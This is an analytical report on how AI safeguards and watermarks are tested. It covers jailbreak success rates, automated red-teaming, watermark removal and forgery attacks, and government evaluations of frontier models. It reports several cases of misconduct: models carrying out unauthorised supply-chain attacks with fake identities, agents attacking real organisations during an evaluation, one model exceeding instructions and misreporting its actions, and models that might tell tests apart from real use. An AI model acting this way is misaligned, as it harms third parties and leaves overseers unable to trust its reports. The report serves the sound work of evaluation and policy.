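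Developers' own tests in 2026 show a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks than Nasr and colleagues found. SC Media reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5, released in June, the safeguards blocked every offensive cyber task when nobody tried to evade them. An automated attacker that could continue for up to 400 turns, and go back a step when blocked, succeeded 5.4% of the time. It succeeded 56.6% of the time against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic added that most of the tasks were simple and that it had not seen successful jailbreaks on more realistic ones.

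Anthropic also told ITPro that outsiders competing for rewards had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. If testers are equally likely to find a jailbreak in any hour, the calculation used for 1,000 failed attacks suggests that finding one takes more than about 330 hours on average. That would be far longer than AISI's times for other systems, but the estimate depends on how the hours were divided among testers. If 100 people spent 10 hours each, they could all have missed a jailbreak that takes 20 hours of continuous work.

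OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports static and adaptive jailbreak tests separately. In the adaptive tests, the model passes at a given number of attempts only if it resists all of them. The card also reports prompt injection results from Gray Swan, an AI security testing firm. Over 15 attempts, attackers had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. But these attacks came from competitions held before Astra's release, so the test measures how well Astra resists repeated known attacks more than how well it resists attacks adapted to it.

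OpenAI also says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can favor a new model. According to the system card, attacking programs designed the fixed set of jailbreaks to defeat earlier models, so those models are expected to score lower. To make the test fairer, OpenAI took half the attacks from a program it had not used in training Astra.

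A model can also resist jailbreaks by refusing too much. SecureBio, an outside organisation, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the biological requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of harmless requests allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Fable 5.1 also blocks some harmless uses as a precaution. A model that refused everything would pass any jailbreak test, so a test result means little without the refusal rate for harmless requests.

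Most of these figures come from companies testing their own products, and their definitions affect the results. Four private firms found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's internal testers, who could read the model's reasoning and the internal safety policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop cyberattacks. OpenAI then took steps to block these jailbreaks. The two groups may have applied different criteria, but anyone who saw only the private firms' result would have thought the model was harder to jailbreak than it was.

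### Has automation made adaptive testing cheap?

Automated attacks were once a poor substitute for human attackers. One well-known attack program made 256,000 queries (512 in each of 500 rounds) to produce a single short string of text. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, the automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected group of cases, while the human competitors succeeded in all of them. This comparison somewhat favours the humans, because a case counted as a human success if any competitor succeeded.

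Automated attackers have since improved. In February 2026, AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI writes in the Astra system card that newer attacking programs, such as its own GPT-Red, make testing more effective for the same amount of compute. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) also concludes that automation saves time and money, but that human oversight is still needed. It warns that success rates can change from one session to the next, so a single run may not be reproducible.

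Thorough testing is still expensive. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an AI chip. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million. Large AI companies can easily afford this, but small ones and university laboratories usually can't.

Despite the money spent, the search was incomplete. The best attack that OpenAI's programs found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The 0% showed only that OpenAI had fixed that weakness, because the attack was by then in effect a static one. AISI's experts were still finding other universal jailbreaks in the same product, often within hours.

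Cheaper automation will also help attackers, so a measurement of effort needs a date, much as a lock's picking time does.

### What the experiments leave out

Nasr and colleagues tested each safeguard mainly on its own, while companies usually combine several. GPT-5.6, for example, is trained to refuse dangerous requests. A quick filter then sends conversations on sensitive topics to a slower model, which can block an answer. On the larger models in the family, another system monitors the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while the model is writing it. OpenAI may also restrict or ban an account that keeps making suspicious requests.

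These layers matter because a serious attack usually takes many steps. OpenAI estimates that a harmful cyber operation would require dozens or even hundreds of exchanges with the model. Its monitoring system caught 80.6% of a deliberately difficult set of cyber cases. If it had the same independent chance of catching each request, the chance of missing five in a row would be:

0.194^5 ≈ 0.03%

A universal jailbreak undermines this calculation, because a technique that gets past the monitor once may do so every time. Some of the jailbreaks AISI found in GPT-5.6 allowed long tasks, such as finding a software flaw and developing a way to exploit it. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks got past combinations of filters, although they accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

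Account bans are harder to evaluate in a laboratory. An adaptive attacker may need hundreds of failed attempts before one works, and on a real product each failure could draw attention to the account. Testers with special access probably don't face this risk, so the time they take may understate the effort a real attacker would need. But bans will deter few people if opening a new account is easy, or if an attacker can practise on a similar model elsewhere. Testers could measure the effect by working from ordinary accounts and recording how many are banned before an attack succeeds.

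None of this helps with models that people can download. Users can switch off the filters, cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and work unmonitored, and the developer can't fix copies that people already have. Watermarked pictures raise a similar problem, because anyone with a copy can try to remove the mark in private.

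## Experiments and proofs on removing and forging watermarks

Removing a watermark means getting a detector to miss it. Two laboratories could therefore attack the same watermark in the same way but report very different success rates because they set the detector differently.

### How a detector reaches a result

A detector gives each item a score and reports a watermark if the score reaches a threshold. Many image watermarks hide a message in bits (ones and zeros), and the score is the number of bits that match the expected message. An unmarked photograph matches about half of them by chance. In watermarked text, a secret key makes the AI model favour certain words wherever several would fit, and the detector looks for that pattern. In an illustration from Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026), 7 of 8 of these word choices match the key in watermarked text, compared with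 4 of 8 in ordinary text.

Eight words are too few for a reliable result. If each word in ordinary text has an even chance of matching, 3.5% of eight-word passages will have at least seven matches. The chance of at least 70 matches out of 80 is less than one in a billion, so text watermarks work much better on long passages.

In this example, an image watermark carries a 100-bit message, and someone damages the marked images so that each bit has only a 65% chance of being read correctly. The table shows the effect of changing only the detection threshold.

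| Matching bits required | False alarms per million unmarked photos | Damaged marks detected |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 44,000 | 91% |
| 62 | 10,500 | 77% |
| 66 | 900 | 46% |
| 69 | 90 | 23% |

If a law required detectors to find 75% of damaged watermarks, this watermark would pass at a threshold of 62 and fail at 66. A required detection rate therefore means little unless the law also limits false alarms.

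Researchers don't agree on that limit. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), the largest benchmark of image watermarks, allows one false alarm in 10,000. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of its own watermark, allows one in 1,000. Google's researchers also criticise two common shortcuts. Some researchers choose a separate threshold for each kind of damage, although a detector in real use needs a single one. Others calculate the false alarm rate by treating the bits of an unmarked image as coin tosses, as the table above does, although the bits of real images often don't behave that way. Google's researchers instead measured the rate on a large set of unmarked images.

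### Three tests that are easy to confuse

A law that asks for a "robust" watermark could mean any of three things.

| Test | What happens | The watermark does well if |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processing | People compress, crop or screenshot marked content | The detector still finds the mark |
| Deliberate removal | Somebody alters marked content to get rid of the mark | The detector still finds it, or the content is ruined |
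| Forgery | Somebody tries to put the mark on content the AI never made | The detector finds no mark |

The European code treats ordinary processing separately from attacks, and California's AB 3211 would have required tests of both removal and forgery. Good results on one test don't guarantee good results on another. Lowering the detection threshold makes a watermark harder to remove, because an attacker has to destroy more of it, but it also makes forgery easier, because a forger needs to get fewer bits right. A company that published only its removal results could improve them just by lowering the threshold.

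### Ordinary processing

The best image watermarks now survive most ordinary processing. *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (Simons, 2026) reports that Google had used SynthID on more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025, and that OpenAI has since adopted it for images. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version for outside partners, on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of alteration, including rotation, compression, added text and combinations of these. The detector found 99.98% of the marks when the strength of each alteration varied randomly and 99.72% at the most severe settings, where seven competing models scored between 54% and 83%.

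Google chose the alterations and ran the test, but the lead over competitors is large. The paper calls the severe settings "worst", meaning the strongest version of each ordinary alteration. No attacker was trying to remove the mark, though readers could easily misunderstand "worst" to mean that one was.

Even a test of ordinary image processing depends on which alterations it includes. *MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the VINE watermark against noise, blur, compression and changes in contrast and brightness, and more than 99% of its message bits survived each of them. Cropping was not among these five alterations. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) found that cropping less than 1% of the image destroyed the VINE watermark.

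### Removal experiments up to 2025

Most removal attacks belong to a few families. Distortion attacks apply ordinary edits, often more strongly than usual. Regeneration attacks use an AI model to rebuild the picture and try to erase the faint watermark signal in the process. Adversarial attacks search for small changes that mislead a detector, and overwriting attacks add a second watermark over the first.

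*WAVES* (2024) was the first large benchmark to combine distortion, regeneration and adversarial attacks. It used 20 attacks, mainly on the watermarks Stable Signature, Tree-Ring and StegaStamp. According to the survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), *WAVES* exposed previously unrecognised weaknesses in all three. The benchmark is now mostly of historical interest because both watermarks and attacks have changed considerably.

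Later in 2024, the AI conference NeurIPS held a watermark removal contest called "Erasing the Invisible", which judged entrants on both removal and image quality. Attackers knew very little about the watermarks in the "black-box" track and somewhat more in the "beige-box" track. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) describes the attacks that won both tracks.

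The fifth-place entry, out of 65, may be more revealing because it suggests that the skill isn't limited to one exceptional group. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) reports removing the mark from all 150 test images with little loss of quality. StegaStamp was a hard target, since Abud and colleagues still rank it as the most robust of the 26 watermarks they tested that can be added to a finished image.

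UnMarker, an attack published in 2025, was supposed to work on any image watermark without access to the detector, but later tests suggest that it doesn't. When Cao and colleagues tried it on eight watermarks that carry messages, 92% of the bits survived on average. It did better against Tree-Ring, where detection fell from 100% to 46%. They found that it took more than 700 seconds per image on an A100 chip, whereas *DeMark* (2026) reports a maximum of five minutes, along with a noticeable loss of image quality. Both teams were promoting rival attacks, so they had a reason to make UnMarker look weak, although Cao and colleagues used its published settings. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) proposes a watermark designed to resist UnMarker.

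### Newer attacks, including on SynthID

Cao and colleagues also attacked the SynthID watermark in Google's own products. They applied nine removal methods to each of 20 images from Imagen 3, then asked the Gemini assistant whether it could still find the mark. Eight methods succeeded on all 20 images, and one failed on all 20.

Twenty images are a small sample, but 20 successes out of 20 imply a true success rate of at least 86%, with 95% confidence. Gemini detected all 20 marks after the unsuccessful attack, so the check evidently worked. Of the successful attacks, some badly damaged the pictures, and the researchers' own, MarkNull, preserved quality best.

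SynthID resisted only one of the nine attacks, a simple form of regeneration that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. Gowal and colleagues, who made SynthID, had written that they specifically tested it against weak regeneration attacks of this kind. Google's researchers say that perfect security is impossible and that they aim to make important attacks difficult and expensive.

The cost of removing watermarks is falling quickly. A faster version of MarkNull takes half a second per image, which costs about 0.02 cents at the $1.50 an hour assumed earlier for an A100, compared with 29 cents for UnMarker. Pleimling and colleagues removed several kinds of protective mark with ordinary image-editing models that anyone can download or pay to use. These models outperformed specialised attacks, including UnMarker, in all four of their comparisons. More capable models removed the marks better, so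 general progress in AI can weaken a watermark even if no one is trying to attack it.

Claims about removal need the same scrutiny as claims about robustness. MarkNull reduced the share of correct bits to 53% on average across eight watermarks, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But for VINE the figure was 65%, the same as in the threshold example above. If VINE's message has 100 bits and the errors are independent, a detector that allows about 1% false alarms would still find roughly 77% of the marks. Two other watermarks, at 42% and 43%, pulled the average down. Cao and colleagues themselves note that a figure well below 50% can mean the attack has inverted the message, which a defender could then read by flipping every bit.

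Abud and colleagues tested 32 watermarks against 34 attacks, using 2,000 source images, and found none that resisted every attack. Many modern watermarks tolerated moderate compression, blur and small crops, but many failed when the picture was rotated by an odd angle. Regeneration did the most damage to marks added after the picture was made. Marks built into the generation process survived it much better, and the researchers recommend them where regeneration is the main threat. That advice may already be out of date, because MarkNull reduced Gaussian Shading, one of their two best examples, to below 50%.

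Overwriting a watermark with a different one worked less well, but applying the same watermark a second time usually erased the original unless the method used a secret key. To do this, an attacker would have to know which watermark an image carries. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) found that a small program could identify the watermark from the image alone, so keeping the choice of watermark secret offers little protection.

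Defenders are at a disadvantage when a new attack appears. Google can update its detector at any time, but it can't change the watermarks in pictures that are already circulating.

### How a report can say 99% and still mislead

Imagine that a company tests its watermark on 10,000 images, allows one false alarm in 1,000, and publishes these invented but realistic results.

| Alteration | Marks detected |
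|---|---|
| Compression | 99.9% |
| Resizing | 99.8% |
| Colour filter | 99.7% |
| Added caption | 99.4% |
| Cropping | 99.2% |
| Screenshot | 98.6% |
| **Average** | **99.4%** |

The company's numbers are all correct. Then someone who wants to pass off a fake as a news photograph runs the company's images through a downloaded image model, and the detector finds the watermark in only 6% of them. This doesn't contradict the company's results, because the company never tested deliberate removal.

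Adding a removal attack to the list would not necessarily help. If the company averaged 99.4% on 39 ordinary alterations and added this attack as the fortieth test, the overall average would still be 97%. An attacker needs only one method that works, so the lowest result matters far more than the average.

### Audio and text

Audio watermarks have similar problems. *SweepMark* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) attacked four of them on two collections of recorded speech, without access to the watermarking systems. The average success rates were 92% and 96%, and speech-recognition software could still transcribe most of the words.

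Text has less room than images to hide a watermark. Goedecke (2026) explains in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that digital images contain a lot of noise people can't see, while readers notice almost any change to a sentence. Anthropic's Claude models released since 2 August 2026 still watermark their text, using a method based on Google's text version of SynthID. Keverenge (2026) says in *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* that the watermark can survive some editing.

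*Anthropic给Claude装了隐形卧底！全球生效* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes a study in which a paraphrasing tool removed the watermark from 58 of 59 texts with detectable watermarks, at a cost of about four US cents. The study probably tested another company's watermark, since Anthropic had not yet released a detector. The European code lists paraphrasing among the ordinary operations that marking must survive, so the line between ordinary processing and removal is especially blurred for text.

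### Forgery

Forgery has received much less testing than removal, although a false mark can do just as much harm. A politician caught on camera could point to a forged AI watermark on the genuine photograph and call the photograph fake. WARP measures whether marks survive but does not count forgeries. Google's published results for SynthID-O cover image quality and ordinary alterations.

In April 2026, a software developer said it was possible to strip SynthID from images and to insert it into other works. Weatherbed reported in *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* that Google denied this. A published forgery test could help settle such disputes.

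To prevent forgery, Gowal and colleagues describe training Google's SynthID to tie each mark to the content of its picture, so that a mark copied from one image should not work on another. They also suggest accepting a mark only if the picture matches a stored record of something Google's systems generated. That would stop even a perfectly forged mark, but keeping records of billions of images is expensive.

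Human work can also acquire an AI watermark without any forgery. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*, notes that Claude's marks can appear on human writing that Claude has edited. 新智元 adds that translations by Claude carry the mark, and that a detector can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it only revised. A reader might therefore wrongly conclude that a machine came up with the text, even when the detector correctly shows that Claude processed it.

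### The impossibility theorem

Each experiment so far leaves open the possibility that somebody will design a better watermark. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that there is a limit to what any design can achieve. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without significantly reducing the quality of the content. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

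- The attacker can judge whether an altered output is still as good a response to the original request.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a long series of such changes can lead from any good output to any other.

The attacker does not need the secret key, access to the detector or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

An exam question has many possible good essays as answers, and a detector can flag only a small fraction of them without accusing too many honest students. The attacker starts with a watermarked essay, changes a few words at random, and keeps the change only if the essay is no worse. After enough rounds, the essay is effectively a random choice from all the good ones, regardless of the starting essay. The detector is no more likely to flag it than an essay with no connection to the key, so with a false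 alarm rate of 1%, the attacker escapes detection 99% of the time.

The simplest version of the theorem guarantees a lower success rate:

P(success) ≈ (1 − false alarm rate) ÷ 2

With a false alarm rate of 10%, this gives 45%. The formula divides by two because this version guarantees success only when the original output is of at least median quality. A fuller version gets close to the 99% in the essay example if the second assumption also holds for lower-quality outputs.

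The number of attempts needed is proportional to t ÷ p, where p is the chance that a random change preserves quality and t is the number of successful changes needed before the result stops depending on the starting point. The theorem does not give the size of t for a real photograph or essay. If t is very large, removal could be possible in principle but require too many attempts in practice.

Most criticism of the theorem will probably concern the second assumption. A question with only one correct answer has no other good outputs to move to, but it also leaves no room for a watermark. Zhang and colleagues argue that watermarking needs many good outputs to choose from, so the assumption should hold wherever a watermark is possible. That is plausible, but having many good outputs doesn't guarantee that small changes can connect them.

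The final output may also differ a lot from the original, so the theorem is less useful to someone who wants to keep one exact picture than to a student who needs only an essay that would earn the same grade. The theorem doesn't rule out weak watermarks, and it doesn't cover forgery.

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three text watermarks, using 200-token passages (a token is a word or part of one). Average detection scores, which had ranged from 3.5 to 8.2, fell to between 0.7 and 1.6. These are below the threshold of 1.645, at which a detector would flag 5% of unmarked texts. GPT-4, as judge, only slightly preferred the originals. Perhaps nearly half the passages with the watermark that averaged 1.6 would still have been flagged at that lenient threshold, but the researchers expected further rounds of the attack to weaken the marks more. The attack also worked on two image watermarks.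 The researchers predicted that better AI models would make both assumptions easier to satisfy, and the 2026 results with ordinary image-editing models fit that prediction.

### Why a removable watermark can still be useful

A watermark that experts can remove can still be useful against most people. Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks can help keep AI-generated material out of training data, trace exact copies, and make cheating and misinformation less convenient.

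The first weeks of Claude's text watermark partly support this. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reports that removal tools spread within days, and that one project gained over 4,500 stars on GitHub. But many of the tools only strip hidden characters or information attached to a file, which leaves the pattern of word choices intact. One developer admitted that the rewriting needed to remove that pattern did not work yet. Many people who try to remove a watermark will therefore fail, at least for a while.

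Suppose 1,000 people post watermarked images without saying that AI made them. Of these, 950 leave the watermark alone, 40 try to remove it with a tool that doesn't work, and 10 remove it with one that does. If the detector finds 99% of intact watermarks, it identifies about 980 of the 1,000 images. That is a good result for a social media platform that wants to label AI content. It helps a newspaper editor much less, because someone who creates a fake to deceive a newspaper is far more likely to be among the 10 who remove the watermark.

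Casual removal may also get easier. In August, nobody could confirm which tools worked on Claude's text, because Anthropic had not released its detector. The European code requires signatories to provide a detector, and once people can check their results, they will probably share the tools that work and abandon the rest.

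## What testing of AI models under public rules has shown so far

Academics who break a watermark or a safeguard choose their own targets and usually want to publish. Government testers and outside evaluators generally need the developer's cooperation and often keep some findings private. Almost everything they have published is about AI models and their safeguards. Europe's watermarking duty is new and its test results are not public, so there is hardly any record of mandated watermark tests yet.

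### Who tests, and on what terms

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023, one of the longest records of such testing. By its December 2025 trends report, AISI had studied more than 30 systems and found vulnerabilities in every one it tested. AISI is part of a government department, so developers don't choose it the way a vendor chooses a certification laboratory. But they do decide whether to let it examine a model before release, which gives it some reason not to offend them. No published evidence shows that this has softened AISI's findings, but the trends report avoids comparing developers, so a buyer can't use it to choose between them.

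AISI often tests models with some safeguards switched off. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but it doesn't measure robustness. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which nobody had deliberately planted a way in. AISI warns that these results do not reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on, as in public use. The results show how much harm the safeguards have to prevent, but a separate test is needed to find out whether they do.

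The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could take control about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

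CAISI published a comparison of named products the same month. Under a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure model CAISI tested from the Chinese company DeepSeek answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without an invitation because anyone can download them. A gap that large is informative, at least about a well-known attack. But CAISI belongs to a department whose job includes promoting American industry, so independent replication would be useful.

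METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit outside evaluator, investigated an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Its investigation gave the public an account that OpenAI had not written, but only after the damage was done.

Governments have also tried opening testing to the public. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three exercises from late 2024, organised by the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. The first, with NIST, enrolled 457 US residents, who tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser get facts wrong and a film guide reveal spoilers. In the second, with a US government partner the paper doesn't name, testers chosen from the 30 highest scorers attacked office software at a security conference.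 The third, with Singapore's media regulator, tested for cultural bias across nine countries and languages.

These exercises show that a government can recruit capable testers whom no developer picked. They are weaker evidence of how robust the products are. The companies at the conference had applied to take part, so those expecting an embarrassing result probably stayed away, and the paper gives no success rates for any system.

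### What the developers publish

Most of what developers report to Europe's AI Office is not published, so the most detailed public documents are the system cards that companies release with new models. These cards can also include the summary that California's SB 53 requires.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September 2026, has separate sections on tests by AISI and by Apollo Research, a safety organisation. Judging by the table of contents, these sections take up at most four of the roughly 50 pages on alignment (whether the model does what its developers intend) and on how easily others can monitor the model. Page counts are a crude measure, and AISI publishes some reports of its own, but OpenAI wrote nearly all of the account that most readers will see.

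OpenAI also has a large say in what outside testers examine. According to Ahmad and colleagues, its internal teams generally make the initial choice of areas to test, because they know the model best, and outside experts then refine or widen the list. OpenAI decides which version of the model the testers get. Testing under this arrangement has still found unexpected behavior, such as cases in which GPT-4o's speech feature unintentionally imitated the user's voice.

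Different tests of the same model can lead to opposite conclusions. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, based on a new set of evaluations. AISI tested Astra before its release and found the opposite for one kind of behaviour. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra created fake identities and added malicious code to simulated open-source projects.

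Both results could be correct. AISI tested only a cybersecurity exercise, and switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity. OpenAI's evaluations were much broader. But a reader who had only the company's overview would not have guessed that Astra did worse than its predecessors on anything so serious. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI presents as better alignment is a warning sign.

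### Has a test stopped a release?

A test that can fail a product should eventually fail one that the company wanted to sell, as OpenAI's own tests did in September 2026. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after its researchers raised safety concerns. The tests showed that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to accurately report what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

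This failure is better evidence than any number of reported passes, because cancelling a flagship product is expensive and a company is unlikely to do it for show. It also counts against the view that a company can't be trusted to test itself at all. But one failure doesn't show how strict the tests were, or how many weak models had passed them earlier. These were also alignment tests, and a model that follows its user's instructions faithfully can still be jailbroken.

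AISI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 28 September, when the model was already on sale. The table compares AISI's test and other outside tests with OpenAI's decision.

| Product | Tester | Finding | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | Two vulnerabilities that allowed a takeover | OpenAI fixed both |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | Universal jailbreak | OpenAI changed the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version |
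| GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI | Universal jailbreaks in every round | OpenAI worked to fix each one |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of simulations | OpenAI released the model |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Exceeded instructions and misreported its actions | OpenAI cancelled the release |

The outside tests led to repairs, but none is known to have led to a cancellation. There are innocent explanations for this. A jailbreak is often easier to patch than a model's general tendency to overstep, and OpenAI may reasonably have judged that its filters would stop the attacks AISI saw when testing without them. AISI also publishes findings rather than granting approvals, so there is no reason to expect its tests alone to block a product.

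GPT-5.5 is the most worrying case. OpenAI said its own outside red-teamers had confirmed that the final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that AISI was never able to check this properly, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim. A certification scheme would at least have withheld a certificate until the testing laboratory had finished its work.

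One outside test led the tester to change one of its own decisions. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. The agents had open internet access, as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the simulated networks the agents could attack and some systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI considers this a possible contributing cause.

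AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most testing after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs evaluations. The supply-chain test of GPT-6 Astra avoided the danger of such evaluations by having language models simulate the whole environment, which made the test somewhat less realistic. If a law had made model releases depend on AISI alone, the pause would have left companies waiting or pushed the government to grant exceptions, much like the queues for FIPS 140 validation.

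### An American testing framework that nobody can read

The US government finalised a voluntary framework for testing leading models in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a freedom of information request and then sued. The administration declined to produce the key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

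Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a small news site that links to the government's letter, reports that the 30 records the administration withheld total only 60 pages. They include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government says it can't release any part of them. Protect Democracy had also asked for documents identifying the framework's "trusted partners" and its legal authority.

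Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of untested weaknesses would help attackers. The reason for protecting all seven pages of the framework is less clear. California published the conclusions of its voting machine review and kept the attack details confidential, and the whole Common Criteria methodology is public. American officials may be running strict tests that have already changed what companies release. But as long as outsiders don't know who does the testing, what they attack or what happens after a failure, a customer can learn almost nothing from a company's statement that it took part.

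### Volkswagen and the product that recognised its test

Even a published test with a clear pass mark can mislead if the product behaves differently during testing. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the established example involving a legally required test. To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer had to show that the car met emission limits in a laboratory. The car stood on rollers while a driver followed a fixed, published pattern of speeds.

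Volkswagen's software monitored signals such as speed, steering wheel position, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the test, it ran the emission controls fully. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A laboratory that followed the procedure perfectly would still have passed the cars, so neither a stricter auditor nor repeating the same test would have exposed the problem.

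The discovery came when researchers at West Virginia University, working for a nonprofit, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, while a car from another maker mostly complied. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Europe began adding road tests to its approval process in 2017.

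An AI model that could tell a test from ordinary use might mislead its testers, so a good result in an obvious test is weaker evidence than it looks. Catching such a model may also be getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Is red-teaming security theatre?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found that exercises called red-teaming differed in their purpose, in what people tested, in the testers' resources and in the decisions that the results informed. They accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively behind closed doors. But they argue that presenting it as the answer to every risk comes close to security theatre, which means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer.

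Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue in *Security practices in AI development* that red-teaming helps make companies' safety claims acceptable to the public even though the tests can't support the guarantees that policymakers want. Testers can sample only a tiny fraction of what a general-purpose model might do, and inferring the rest requires assumptions about where its failures lie. They also cite an experiment in which retraining on fewer than 100 examples was enough to break a model's alignment, so test results may no longer apply once someone retrains the model.

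The record doesn't support the broad charge that this testing is only a performance for the public. Testers have steadily found real flaws, and companies have fixed them. The British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes strengthening safeguards with developers as one of the main uses of the institute's findings.

But finding and fixing flaws is different from certifying a product. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks against new models to check that the fixes still work, which is good practice but a static test. A company that cites its red-teaming as proof that a product is safe is relying on how little the testers found at the end, and the published results give very little information about what they missed. The criticism that red-teaming is theatre applies fairly well to this use of it.

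### A short and selective record

The record is too short to show how often outside tests would stop a bad product. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026. Even if outsiders had tested 30 models and no developer had cancelled a release as a result, the true cancellation rate could still be nearly 10%, by the same calculation as for a run of failed attacks.

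Publication is also selective, sometimes to the company's disadvantage. A model that fails badly may never be released or get a system card, so the public may not hear about the failure. The public learned of GPT-6.1 Astra from a *Wall Street Journal* report, which OpenAI then confirmed. Other companies may also have quietly dropped models, in which case their internal tests are stricter than they appear.

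Nobody has an agreed way to measure the flaws that testers miss, either. One possibility comes from ecologists, who estimate an animal population by comparing two separate catches. Suppose one red team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 5 are the same. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws, so it may have found a quarter of all of them:

total flaws ≈ 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60

Together the two teams found 30 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 30 or so undiscovered. This estimate will usually be too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws first. It also depends on when two jailbreaks count as the same flaw. Testers have no common rule for that, so fifty rewordings of one trick could count as one flaw or as fifty.

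Even this rough method needs two teams that search separately under the same conditions and report which findings they share. In the tests of GPT-6 Astra, the private firms had less access than OpenAI's own testers and found no qualifying jailbreak. The two searches therefore shared no findings, and the formula gives no estimate.

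## How a statute could make test results informative

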